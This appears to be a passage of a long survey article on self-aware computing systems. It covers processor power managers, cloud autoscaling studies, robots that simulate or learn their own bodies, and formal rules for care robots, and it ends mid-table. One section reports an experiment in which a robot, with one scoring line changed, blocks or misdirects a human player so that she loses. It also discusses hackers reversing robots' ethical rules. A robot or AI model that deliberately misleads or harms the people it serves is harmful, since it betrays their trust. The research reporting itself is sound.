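| Manager | Target within reach | Lower power limit | Background programs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTR | Cut power by 25%, speed within 10% of target | Settled in 1.28 s | Kept to the limit, faster than both managers that put power first |
| Speed first | Cut power by 25%, speed within 10% of target | Adapted | Speed within about 5% of target, but power over 30% above the limit |
| Power first | Ran faster than necessary and used the whole power budget | Adapted | Kept to the limit, but much slower than the target |
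| One large controller, power first | Ran faster than necessary and used the whole power budget | Settled in 2.07 s | Kept to the limit, but much slower than the target |

The researchers repeated the test with three other standard benchmark programs and four machine-learning programs, and mostly found the same pattern. An exception was canneal, which missed its speed target under every manager even in the first phase. It was reading its input one step at a time, so extra cores hardly helped.

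Each of the supervisor's checks took only 30 microseconds, because it just selected gains that engineers had computed beforehand. The controllers beneath it took 2.5 milliseconds out of every 50, but the rival managers had that overhead too. When the researchers ran SPECTR in the background without letting it change any settings, the programs' performance differed by only 0.1 per cent on average.

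These results show that a manager able to change its priorities can avoid the worst failures of managers that cannot, but not that the supervisor's model was necessary. A fairer comparison would have included a manager with both sets of gains and a simple rule for choosing between them, such as "use the power gains whenever the speed target cannot be met within the limit".

### The value of a more accurate model

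A smaller experiment in the same work tests the self-model more directly. A processor's dynamic power is P = C · V² · f, where C is its electrical capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Higher frequencies need higher voltages. On this chip, going from 800 MHz at 0.90 volts to 1,600 MHz at 1.25 volts doubles the frequency but raises dynamic power almost fourfold. A controller that assumes power rises linearly with frequency will therefore be inaccurate over part of the range.

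The researchers compared a controller based on one straight line with a controller that stored three, each for a different range of frequencies, a technique called gain scheduling. Both controllers had to follow a power target that moved from 3.5 watts to 0.5 and then to 1.5 while one of three benchmark programs ran. The controller with three lines responded to changes of target in less than half the time. It also reduced power above the target by 12 per cent for two of the programs, but by only 1 per cent for the third, whose power demand fluctuated most.

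Since the two controllers were of the same type, this is good evidence that a more accurate self-model improves control. The more accurate model required one extra table lookup and a few more stored numbers. But the engineers worked out all three lines at design time, and the researchers left updating the model during operation to future work.

### A cloud design compared on paper

The 2015 article by Lewis and colleagues includes a case study of applications that assemble themselves from cloud services. An online shop might have to choose among several delivery services for each order. Their prices and quality vary, and other applications compete for them. *Architecting Self-aware Software Systems*, by Faniyi, Lewis and colleagues, describes the scenario in more detail.

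In this design, each application sorts incoming requests by the quality promised to the customer. It records how well each service has delivered its promised quality and uses a utility function to find suitable candidates. It then applies a selection strategy, such as searching for the cheapest service or picking any affordable one at random. The random strategy usually costs more but takes less time.

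Lewis and colleagues assessed this design using the architecture trade-off analysis method, without running it under a workload. In this method, assessors work through scenarios to identify design decisions that carry risks or that improve one quality but worsen another. They compared the design with an established three-layer architecture for self-managing software, and judged that the self-aware design dealt better with changes in goals, demand and available services. They identified three trade-off points involving adaptability in the self-aware design and two in the baseline. Their analysis also suggested that the self-aware design might have higher communication overhead, because its parts exchange data instead of sharing one store of knowledge.

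This kind of analysis can help engineers notice a problem before they build anything, but it cannot show how well the finished system would perform. Faniyi (2015) makes the same point about his comparison of architectures in *Self-Aware Software Architecture Style and Patterns for Cloud-Based Applications*, describing its results as indicators of expected behaviour. The case study therefore supports self-awareness as a way to organise a design, but contains no measurements to test the central hypothesis.

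### Measured results from autoscaling

Autoscaling automatically adjusts a cloud service's resources to demand. In *Self-Adaptive Trade-off Decision Making for Autoscaling Cloud-Based Services*, Chen and Bahsoon (2016) measured autoscaling on real machines. They ran three copies of RUBiS, a test application modelled on the auction site eBay, and varied the number of users according to traffic records from the 1998 football World Cup. The copies shared a physical machine, so giving one more memory could slow another.

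Their system learned models of this interference while it ran. Every two minutes it updated functions that predicted response time and other qualities from recent demand and settings, including the settings of neighbouring services. It could adjust processor time, memory and the number of requests a service could handle at once. It managed six services with five measures for each, including cost, so it had up to 30 objectives to balance.

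Pareto dominance is not much help with so many objectives, because if one option is much better on nine objectives and another is slightly better on a single one, neither dominates. Chen and Bahsoon therefore used a search method inspired by ant trails to look for good settings on each objective, then a filter to select options that brought large improvements on most objectives and small losses on the rest.

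They compared this system with fixed rules and with three other search methods. In the table, distance is a combined measure of how far a method's results were from the best that any method achieved, so lower is better.

| Method | Distance | Time per decision, best and worst case | Objectives on which the ant-inspired system did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-inspired search and filter | 0.41 | 1.2 s, 50.3 s | n/a |
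| Random search | 0.94 | 3.5 s, 38.9 s | 22 of 30 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.27 | 12.3 s, 69.7 s | 24 of 30 |
| Fixed rules | 1.59 | negligible | 22 of 30 |
| Hill climbing | 1.70 | 6.8 s, 75.1 s | 24 of 30 |

The largest gains were in response time. Under the fixed rules, the six services exceeded their agreed limits by between 215 and 2,371 per cent on average. Under the ant-inspired system, the averages ranged from 0 to 102 per cent. The services fell short of their throughput targets by similar amounts under both methods. The ant-inspired system cost slightly more to run than the fixed rules but stayed within budget. It also gave the services more memory than they needed.

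All four search methods relied on learned models, yet hill climbing did slightly worse than the fixed rules on the combined measure. Chen and Bahsoon attribute this mainly to its slowness, since it often reached the 75-second limit before finding a good answer. A self-model therefore helps little if the system cannot search it quickly enough. Even the ant-inspired system sometimes needed 50 seconds of a two-minute interval, during which demand could change.

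### A simulated comparison of awareness levels

In *Architectural Stability Reasoning using Self-Awareness Principles*, Salama, Bahsoon and Buyya (2019) compared individual levels of self-awareness with an ordinary self-adaptive system that ran a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. They used the same auction application and World Cup traffic pattern, but in a simulated data centre. The targets were a response time of 25 milliseconds, an energy limit and a cost limit.

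The time-aware version used Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it with experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action and r the immediate reward. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next situation. The factor γ determines how much the future counts, and η how quickly the stored value changes. Suppose adding a machine under heavy load has a stored value of 5, and the reward and the discounted future value add up to 9. With η at 0.25, the stored value rises to 6.

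Time awareness gave the best average response time overall and used the least energy. The system also spent less time on adaptation, because it found changes that kept it within its targets for longer:

| Version | Average total time spent on adaptation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-adaptive system | 123.78 s |
| Goal-aware | 127.78 s |
| Meta-self-aware | 103.78 s |
| Time-aware | 75.42 s |

This result is these studies' most direct support for the central hypothesis, because the baseline could adapt too. It also shows that a self-aware system can have lower overhead than a simpler one if it avoids needless changes. However, it is a single simulated case, and Salama and colleagues chose the targets from their own observations. They also computed the meta-self-aware version's strategies in a separate program and exported them to the simulator, so its overhead figure may leave out some of the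 planning.

### Is this adaptive control under a new name?

Sceptics can object that control engineers already had most of this. Adaptive control adjusts a controller during operation when the system's behaviour departs from its model's predictions. Åström and Wittenmark's textbook *Adaptive Control* appeared in 1989, twelve years before IBM's autonomic computing programme. *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems* itself describes self-aware computing as a way to unify overlapping research, without strictly introducing new concepts.

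One reply is that a self-aware system represents its goals explicitly, learns its models while running, and can choose how it learns. Faniyi and colleagues express part of this by adding a learning step to the older loop of observe, decide and act. They leave the choice of learning method to a meta-self-awareness component.

The studies meet these three conditions to different degrees:

| Study | Explicit goals | Models learned while running | Choice of learning method |
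|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTR, in *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems* | Yes | No, engineers prepared them | No |
| Cloud design of Lewis and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the design | No |
| Autoscaling by Chen and Bahsoon | Yes | Yes | Several learning algorithms build the models, but the experiment does not test the choice |
| Simulation by Salama and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the time-aware version | Left to future work |

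The objection largely holds for SPECTR. Gain scheduling and supervisory control are established parts of control theory, and SPECTR's models do not change with experience. Lewis and colleagues' definition of self-awareness excludes systems that cannot update their knowledge. The SPECTR researchers claim only "a slight degree of self-awareness" for their system.

They had good reason to avoid learning, because changing a controller during operation adds overhead and invalidates the formal guarantees engineers established at design time, such as a proof that the system will remain stable. Stored gains let engineers check each controller in advance. For a processor that could overheat, that assurance may matter more than a model that keeps improving.

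The cloud systems have a better claim to differ from adaptive control because they learn, but self-tuning controllers also estimate their models from incoming data. The cloud systems differ mostly in what their models cover. Chen and Bahsoon's system learns which neighbouring services affect its own and weighs 30 objectives without anyone assigning weights. This extends adaptive control substantially, but it can be described without the term "self-aware". Chen and Bahsoon call the system self-adaptive in their article's title, while Chen (2016), in *Self-Aware and Self-Adaptive Autoscaling for Cloud-Based Services*, attributes his broader framework for the same problem to principles of self-awareness.

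These studies do not test the choice of learning method, which is the most distinctive part of the reply. The version that Salama and colleagues call meta-self-aware plans by treating the system and its surroundings as opponents in a game, and it does not switch between learning methods. The nearest test is the camera experiment, where cameras learned which strategy to use but often did little better than cameras that switched at random.

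*Embodied Self-Aware Computing Systems* (Hoffmann, Jantsch and Dutt, 2020) also includes self-assessment, in which a system compares its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour and assesses how reliable its own data is. One example is a monitor for industrial equipment that starts with no model of the machine. It groups measurements into stable patterns and reports an error if an output changes while the inputs stay the same. Slow drift can indicate wear. In tests on an electric motor and a ventilation system, the monitor correctly classified every normal state, wear condition and breakdown. It does not work for machines whose behaviour depends on their history in complicated ways.

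A similar check would help the phone in the earlier example. If the frame rate falls while the game and the setting stay the same, that suggests heat or a faulty sensor. The phone can then correct the right part of its model.

### Use in software engineering

Researchers have used self-awareness for many other software tasks. Salama and colleagues, citing a 2019 systematic review by Elhabbash and others, list uses including better adaptation, guarantees about service quality and the assembly of services without human help. *Synergizing Domain Expertise with Self-Awareness in Software Systems* (Chen, Bahsoon and Yao, 2020) reports that engineers have applied self-awareness design patterns to cloud management, processor scheduling, sensor networks and cameras. This breadth shows that the patterns are adaptable, but judging their benefits requires comparisons like the ones above.

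Chen, Bahsoon and Yao also criticise the common practice of inserting a standard learning algorithm into such systems and leaving it to learn everything from data. Engineers often know things that the algorithm would learn slowly or miss. For instance, they may know from a design document that two features of a program cannot run together, so the algorithm need not try settings that combine them. Building in this knowledge takes more work and makes the algorithm less general, but it can improve the results and make the system easier to control. The processor with three stored power models supports this view, because its engineers knew where the voltage changed and divided the frequency range accordingly.

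Such knowledge covers only the conditions that engineers expect. *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) argues that current systems, including those that learn, can handle only changes within the range they were built for. A phone with settings A, B and C can learn that heat has slowed B, but it cannot develop a setting D or accept a kind of goal that its software cannot represent. Weyns and colleagues propose systems that would detect such a gap, try out new designs in an isolated test environment and install components from online "warehouses". The proposal is a vision, with no working system to test. People would still write the components and could limit what the system may do.

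## Robots that simulate their own actions before choosing one

Alan Winfield thinks that robots may need self-models to be safe and ethical. In *Robots with Internal Models* (2014), he proposes that a robot simulate each of its possible actions before choosing one, so that it can look for hazards while it runs. Engineers usually prepare for hazards at design time, by listing everything that could go wrong and building in a response to each item. Such a list can never be complete for a place like a busy hospital corridor, so a robot that works among people will sooner or later meet a hazard that its engineers did not expect.

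The self-model in this proposal is a complete simulator, much richer than the regression lines and stored gains of a processor controller. It models the robot's body, sensors and control program, as well as its surroundings and any people or other robots nearby. Winfield calls such a robot only minimally self-aware. It would not recognise itself in a mirror, for example.

### The consequence engine

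Winfield's name for the simulator and the machinery around it is the consequence engine. It repeats the following cycle:

1. A tracking system measures the position, speed and direction of everything near the robot, and the engine sets up the simulator to match.
2. The robot's controller lists the possible next actions, such as turning left, driving ahead or standing still.
3. The engine simulates the first action for a few seconds, records where everyone ends up and whether anything collided, then resets the simulator and tries the next action.
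4. An evaluator scores the danger of each outcome, separately for the robot and for each person.
5. A set of rules uses the scores to block some actions or to rank them all, and the controller chooses from what remains.

Suppose a delivery robot is on its way to a hospital ward while a visitor, looking at her phone, walks towards the top of a staircase. The engine might produce these invented scores, where 0 is safe and 10 is fatal:

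| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to visitor | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the ward | 0 | 9 | She falls down the stairs |
| Stand still | 0 | 9 | She falls down the stairs |
| Cross her path slowly | 3 | 2 | She bumps into the robot and stops |
| Cross her path fast | 5 | 5 | The robot knocks her over |
| Drive to the staircase | 10 | 9 | Both fall |

In the rule Winfield sketches, the engine forwards the actions that are safe for the robot if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. Otherwise, it forwards the actions that are least dangerous for the person. The visitor's safety scores differ across actions, so the robot crosses her path slowly, at some risk to itself.

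The same rule fails if she is walking away from the stairs. Her danger score is then 0 unless the robot crosses her path. Because her scores still differ between actions, the engine allows every action that scores 0 for her, including the one that sends the robot down the stairs. Using the robot's own score to break ties would fix this.

Winfield argues that an engine that only blocks actions cannot make a robot less safe. If it wrongly blocks a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly allows a dangerous one, the robot does what it would have done anyway. This is true of each error alone, but an engine that makes both might block the safe action the controller would have chosen and allow a dangerous one, which the controller then takes. The argument also doesn't cover the second branch of the rule, which can deliberately send a robot into somebody's path.

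### Keeping other robots out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots that move at about ten centimetres a second. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the engine. Robot H stood in for a human and drove straight ahead, turning only when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle. It could not detect the hole. Robot A could keep H out of the hole only by getting in its way, so that H would turn to avoid it.

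The engine ran on a laptop and started a new cycle every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each cycle. That was enough to simulate about 30 actions for ten seconds each. The researchers defined these actions as points on a grid around the hole and A's goal.

When A was alone, it always avoided the hole on the way to its goal. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and then continued to its goal. This worked in every run, although the paper does not give the number of runs.

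In a third trial, a second stand-in, H2, started at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent (19 runs), including both in 9 per cent (three runs). In the other 14 it saved neither. In one failed run that the paper illustrates, the engine gave neither robot priority, and A tried to head off both until it was too late to save either. The successes came from noise, since the robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, and so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first.

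Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they left it out because they thought such a rule needed ethical grounds, which engineering could not supply. In a blog post, *On Internal Models, Part 2* (2014), Winfield calls the robot "minimally ethical" and says he does not claim an ethicist would accept the description.

The trials showed that a simple robot can predict and prevent harm to another in real time, but not that it needs a simulator to do so. The engine assumed that H would continue in a straight line, so a short geometric rule ("if that line crosses the hole, drive to intercept") might have worked as well, and the trials did not compare such a rule with the simulator.

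Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the method to Nao robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They took their rules from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. One program handled four situations:

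- With nobody in danger and no orders, the robot turned away from a dangerous spot that it had been heading for.
- When the stand-in for a human ordered it to go there, it went.
- When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot blocked its path, although this brought the robot itself closer to the danger.
- When the robot had an order to go elsewhere and the stand-in walked towards danger, it blocked the stand-in first and then carried out the order.

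The stand-in for a person walked at three centimetres a second and the rescuing robot at eight, so the rescuer had plenty of time to intercept it. A real person would leave a robot much less time.

### The price of safety in a corridor

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, measured the drawbacks of using the engine. An e-puck had to travel two metres along a corridor one metre wide while five others moved at random. The researchers counted the robot as in danger whenever another came within 22 centimetres. They compared the engine with a reactive controller that drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. They ran each controller 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation, from matching starting positions.

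| Average per run | Reactive, real | Engine, real | Reactive, simulated | Engine, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

Blum and colleagues report that this safety required about 50 per cent more time and 30 per cent more distance, which is close to the average of the real and simulated runs. For the real robots alone, the increases calculated from the table are 61 and 37 per cent. Time rose more than distance because the robot sometimes stopped to let others pass.

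This is a large gain in safety, but the comparison favours the engine in two ways. First, the engine received every robot's position from an overhead motion-capture system, while the reactive robot had only its short-range sensors, so some of the gain may come from better information. Second, "danger" was defined by a distance of 22 centimetres, which the reactive controller was not designed to keep, rather than by actual collisions, which it did avoid. A reactive robot with the same position data and a larger avoidance distance would have been a stronger baseline.

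### What the simulator leaves out

Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the world the reality gap. Blum and colleagues measured this gap in their simulator by letting six robots drive around for 489 seconds and comparing their paths with the predictions. The error grew as the simulator predicted further ahead, mostly because the tracking system's coordinates were misaligned with the arena by about three degrees. The engine limits this error by replacing its predictions every half second, so they become more accurate as two robots approach each other.

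Simulations would predict people much less accurately than they predicted other robots, because the simulated robots ran exactly the same code as the real ones, and there is no equivalent code for a hospital visitor. Blum and colleagues reply that simple rules can describe pedestrians on a pavement or a crowd in a panic. That is true of some situations, but such rules don't cover a patient who stops to argue with the robot. Two robots with consequence engines might also keep dodging into each other's way, like two people meeting on a narrow pavement, because each would expect the other to go straight on.

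Choosing how far ahead to simulate is also difficult. Too short a simulation misses the hazard, while in too long a simulation nearly every action eventually leads to danger, so the robot never moves. The corridor robot adjusted its horizon between 7.5 and 15 seconds, lengthening it after a safe prediction and shortening it after a dangerous one. Robots with complicated bodies are harder still, because they are slower to simulate. Winfield mentions a humanoid whose simulator ran at a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation, so in half a second it could simulate only an eighth of a second of a single action.

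To save time, the engine also assumes that the robot will stick to one action for the whole simulated period. If the robot could switch once among its 30 actions, there would be 900 sequences to try, and with two switches there would be 27,000. The engine scores only where everyone ends up and how close they come to each other or to a hazard. It doesn't account for the fact that a robot rolling into the path of the visitor on her way to the stairs might frighten her.

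### Robots that learn their own bodies

Engineers wrote the self-models in all these experiments. If one of robot A's wheels had jammed, the engine would have kept simulating a robot with two good wheels. These robots also do not meet the Dagstuhl definition of self-awareness, because they do not learn their models.

Other researchers have worked on the missing part since at least 2006, when Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, described a four-legged robot that worked out the layout of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it started without knowing how its parts fitted together. It learned in a cycle:

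1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. Its program searches for 15 different body plans that would explain the measurements.
3. The program looks for a new movement about which the 15 candidates disagree most, and the robot performs it.
4. The program revises the candidates in the light of the result.

The third step reduces the number of movements the robot has to try. If all the candidates predict that bending a certain joint will tip the robot to the left, trying it reveals little, but if half of them predict a tilt to the right, the result will count against half the candidates. After 16 cycles, the program used the best candidate to work out a way of walking. Ordinary trial and error would have taken hundreds or thousands of physical tests. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not risk so many, since it might damage itself further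 or fall off a cliff.

The researchers ran this method 30 times and did the same with two alternatives that chose their test movements at random. All three used 16 movements and about 250,000 internal simulations. Choosing movements by disagreement found the correct body plan more often and gave more accurate models. The researchers then used the best model to develop 30 gaits and tried them on the real robot. Unlike random movements, these gaits generally carried the robot forward, though not exactly as far as predicted.

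When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot resumed the cycle from its best model, found that the leg was shorter and developed a new gait. This was easier than the original problem because the program kept the body plan fixed and could change only the limb sizes in the model.

The robot comes closer to meta-self-awareness than the smart cameras did, because it uses the disagreement among its own models to decide what to learn next. Across the 30 runs, this disagreement had a correlation of 0.425 with how wrong the models were. A robot that cannot check its models against the truth can therefore use disagreement as a rough estimate of their error, though not a reliable one.

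Later, the robots in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) learned their shape and movement from brief videos of themselves, then used what they learned to plan movements, detect abnormalities and recover from damage. Such methods took for granted which body in the picture was the robot's. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that can pick out its own body among several by finding the one that moves when it issues a command. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body for reaching and for planning around obstacles.

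Self-models that rely on camera images have their own weaknesses. The model in *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) was imprecise at the end of the robot's arm, the part most likely to touch a person. In *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025), Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra found that blurred and noisy images made existing methods worse at predicting a robot's shape, planning its path and recovering from damage. They restored nearly normal performance by cleaning up the images and separating the robot from a cluttered background.

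Some engineers prefer to supply the equations of motion themselves. *Fast and Modular Whole-Body Lagrangian Dynamics of Legged Robots with Changing Morphology* (2025) points out that after a robot is damaged, a neural network cannot predict how it will move until the network has retrained on new data. The paper divides the equations into modules, so they don't have to be derived again when a legged robot loses part of a leg. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) uses equations of this kind to simulate probable kinds of damage, and identifies the actual damage from the robot's motion sensor while it walks with its usual gait. It avoids random test movements because they could harm a damaged robot further. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) combines the two approaches by having the robot learn an explicit model of its joint axes.

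A damaged robot can also adjust its controller directly, without a self-model. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), this often works only if the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulation engineers made beforehand. Self-modelling can handle very large changes but needs a lot of data. This suggests that a self-model is most useful when the change is drastic, and that a simpler method may be enough for a smaller change such as a worn joint.

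A learned body model could replace only one part of the consequence engine, which also needs a model of nearby people. In 2018, Blum and colleagues thought learned models could not yet match the detail and precision of their simulator.

### How one line of code made a helpful robot harmful

A robot that gets better at predicting what will help someone also gets better at predicting what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two Nao robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. One Nao stood in for a human player, and the other was her assistant. Only the assistant had the answer. About once a second, it worked out which button she was heading for and simulated five actions: doing nothing, going to either button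 itself, or pointing to either one. It assumed that she would always follow its advice.

The 2016 preprint of the paper gives the scoring formula. For the player and the assistant separately, the program computes

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. One further line decides which score counts, and the researchers changed only that line:

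| Version | Score it maximises | Player heads for the right button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The player's | Does nothing | Points to the right button, and she switches |
| Competitive | Its own | Goes there first and blocks her | Goes to the right button itself and lets her lose |
| Aggressive | The player's, with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing |

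Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since all three versions need the same predictions. It was almost inevitable in such a small program. We can learn little from the experiment about how easily someone could corrupt a commercial robot, but it does show that an accurate model of people does not ensure that a robot will treat them well.

### Should machines hold explicit ethical rules?

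The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, which engineers design to avoid bad effects, from explicit ones, which can reason about ethics. Slides from PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, describe this distinction. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone is an implicit agent. The robots at the hole are arguably explicit in a small way, because they score harm to others and have a rule for weighing it.

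In their 2017 article, Vanderelst and Winfield argued for explicit ethics in robots. They wrote that as robots make more decisions without supervision, safety is no longer enough, and robots should be able to choose actions that prevent harm and to justify those actions. They put the ethical rules in a separate layer that checks each action before the robot carries it out, so engineers can inspect and formally verify the rules independently of the rest of the robot. Later proposals for governing language-model agents are meant to offer the same advantage.

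A year later the same two researchers published serious doubts about building explicit ethics into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A dishonest manufacturer could hide self-serving behaviour in the rules, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. Users or technicians could choose harmful settings. Worst of all, a hacker could reverse the rules of an entire fleet. The researchers accept that hackers can attack any car, but argue that an ordinary car is much harder to turn into a weapon than one whose conduct depends on a few rules that an attacker can change.

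Vanderelst and Winfield discuss partial remedies for some of these risks. Manufacturers fear for their reputations and can follow ethical standards. Designers can leave out adjustable settings. Encryption could protect the rules, or the robot could check them with a secure server and switch the ethical layer off if the check failed. The two researchers doubt this would stop a determined hacker willing to steal the keys.

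The corridor experiment supports a stronger reply, because its robot had no ethical rules, only a large penalty for any action that brought it too close to another robot. Reversing the sign of that penalty would make it seek out the robots it now avoids. Any machine that predicts people's movements and scores its own actions has this weakness, and a driverless car has to do both to avoid pedestrians. Leaving out explicit ethics would therefore remove the ability to rescue someone without removing much of the danger. The objection is a better reason to protect the scoring rules of all such machines than to keep ethics out of those rules.

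Vanderelst and Winfield changed their conclusion between the two versions of their paper, although the experiments stayed the same. In the 2016 preprint, they recommended ethical robots, provided that legislation prevents their misuse. In 2018 they concluded that the risks raise serious doubts even under strong governance. In both versions they hold that robots are tools and that people remain responsible for what robots do. The two versions differ in the weight they give to hacking, a computer security question that experiments with two small robots cannot answer.

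Someone also has to choose the rules. The consequence engine evaluates actions by their outcomes, partly for practical reasons. Winfield notes in *How Ethical Is Your Ethical Robot*, on Robohub, that a simulator can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's laws as a convenient stand-in and gave them no special authority. A robot that looks after people would need rules about privacy and consent as well as about preventing falls, and designers of care robots have begun to draw such rules from law, ethics and local custom.

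## Care robots that follow legal, ethical and cultural rules

Vanderelst and Winfield took their robots' ethical rules from Asimov's fiction. A care robot needs rules from more authoritative sources. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* for deriving such rules from law, professional guidance and the views of the people concerned. They call them SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

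SLEEC rules represent norms in a form machines can use. Work on these rules is therefore relevant to the claim that self-awareness could help machines take account of norms, although researchers in this field do not describe their robots as self-aware.

### From a principle to a rule

A principle such as dignity is too general for a robot to act on. Townsend and colleagues list what it might require in adult care: addressing a user as Professor or Rabbi, letting her make her own tea if she prefers to, leaving doors open so that she can move about, or helping her to put on religious vestments. Their procedure has five stages:

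1. Choose the principles that matter for this robot and its users.
2. Match each principle to something the robot can perceive or do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that the rules raise.
4. Find conflicts and resolve them where possible.
5. Label the rules, assess their impact and add exceptions.

The second stage often needs a proxy, something observable that stands in for the principle. For example, a robot cannot detect autonomy, so it can ask for a user's assent and recognise a spoken yes or no. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, and extend the procedure to building and verifying the robot. They recommend cancelling the project if the people involved cannot agree on the rules, or if the robot would need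 an ability that nobody can build, and they count that as a good outcome.

### What the rule language can express

Engineers write the rules in a small formal language that stays close to English. Here is an invented rule for a robot that hands out medicine:

*when MedicineRefused then TellCarer within 10 minutes unless disclosureForbidden*

The capitalised words are events, which happen at an instant. The last word is a measure, a value that the robot can look up at any time. A measure can be a true-or-false value, a number or a step on a scale. The part after "unless" is an exception, which researchers call a defeater. An exception can prescribe a different response, and the word "otherwise" can introduce a fallback for a missed deadline.

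The invented rule does less for privacy than it seems to. If the user has forbidden disclosure, the rule simply lapses. The robot no longer has a duty to tell the carer, but no rule prevents it from doing so. To protect the user's secret, the exception needs a ban of its own:

*when MedicineRefused then TellCarer within 10 minutes unless disclosureForbidden then not TellCarer within 12 hours*

### How a checker finds a conflict

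Suppose a nurse adds the safety rule *when PressureDangerous then TellCarer within 5 minutes*. At 9:00 a user who has forbidden disclosure refuses her tablet, so the robot must not contact the carer until 21:00. At 9:30 her blood pressure becomes dangerous, so the robot must contact the carer by 9:35. Each rule is sensible by itself, but the robot will have to break one of them.

In general, a duty to do something between times a and b conflicts with a ban on doing it from c to d if the ban covers that whole period (c ≤ a and b ≤ d). If the ban had ended at 9:33, the robot could have told the carer at 9:34 and obeyed both rules. Several overlapping bans can also combine to block a duty.

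Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, automated the search for such cases. Their tool translates the rules into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for a history (a timed sequence of events and measures) that satisfies a set of logical conditions. To find a conflict like the one above, the solver looks for a history in which one rule comes into force while other obligations block its response. The tool then shows the situation and highlights the words in the rules that cause the clash. It does not cover indirect conflicts, in which no obligation blocks the response outright, so finding no conflict does not prove that the rules can never clash.

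The tool cannot decide how to resolve a conflict. The nurse, the user and a lawyer might lift the ban when blood pressure is dangerous, or have the robot call a doctor instead of the carer. They might also notice that the rules use one event, TellCarer, for two different messages. Splitting it into "tell the carer about the refusal" and "tell the carer about the blood pressure" removes the formal conflict. The carer may still guess that the user has stopped taking her tablets, and people must judge whether that matters.

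The same method finds other defects. Let L(R) be the set of histories that obey every rule in the rule set R. The curtain and fall examples below come from Feng and colleagues.

| Defect | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | No history in L(R) triggers the rule | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and do not open them within 40 minutes of a request |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule leaves L(R) unchanged | "Open within 30 minutes of a request" adds nothing if the robot must signal at once and open within 20 minutes of signalling |
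| Gap (insufficiency) | L(R) contains a history with a harm that somebody has listed | The medicine rules allow the robot to read a prescription aloud in front of visitors |
| Over-restriction | L(R) contains no history with a desired behaviour | After a fall, the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it cannot stay for half an hour |

The test for gaps only finds harms that somebody has thought to list.

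### Two mistakes in a home-help robot's rules

Calinescu and colleagues show both kinds of repair on ALMI, a wheeled robot with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook. One rule required the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person did not assent, the rule banned the call for four minutes. Another rule required a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. When the person did not assent and the alarm went off within two minutes of the fall, the robot could not obey both rules.

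The researchers resolved this by shortening the ban to one minute, so the robot can now always call in time after an alarm. But after that minute, no rule stops the robot from calling for help for someone who has clearly refused it, a drawback the researchers do not discuss. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict and left the user with more say.

The second mistake was more dangerous. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rules stopped the robot from calling for help for the people who most needed it. The researchers limited the ban on calling without assent to users who are responsive. The robot therefore needed a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone answers.

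### Nine case studies

Feng and colleagues tried their tool on rules for nine systems, several of them outside care. Technical and non-technical people wrote each set of rules together.

| System | Rules | Exceptions | Non-technical and technical people | Stage |
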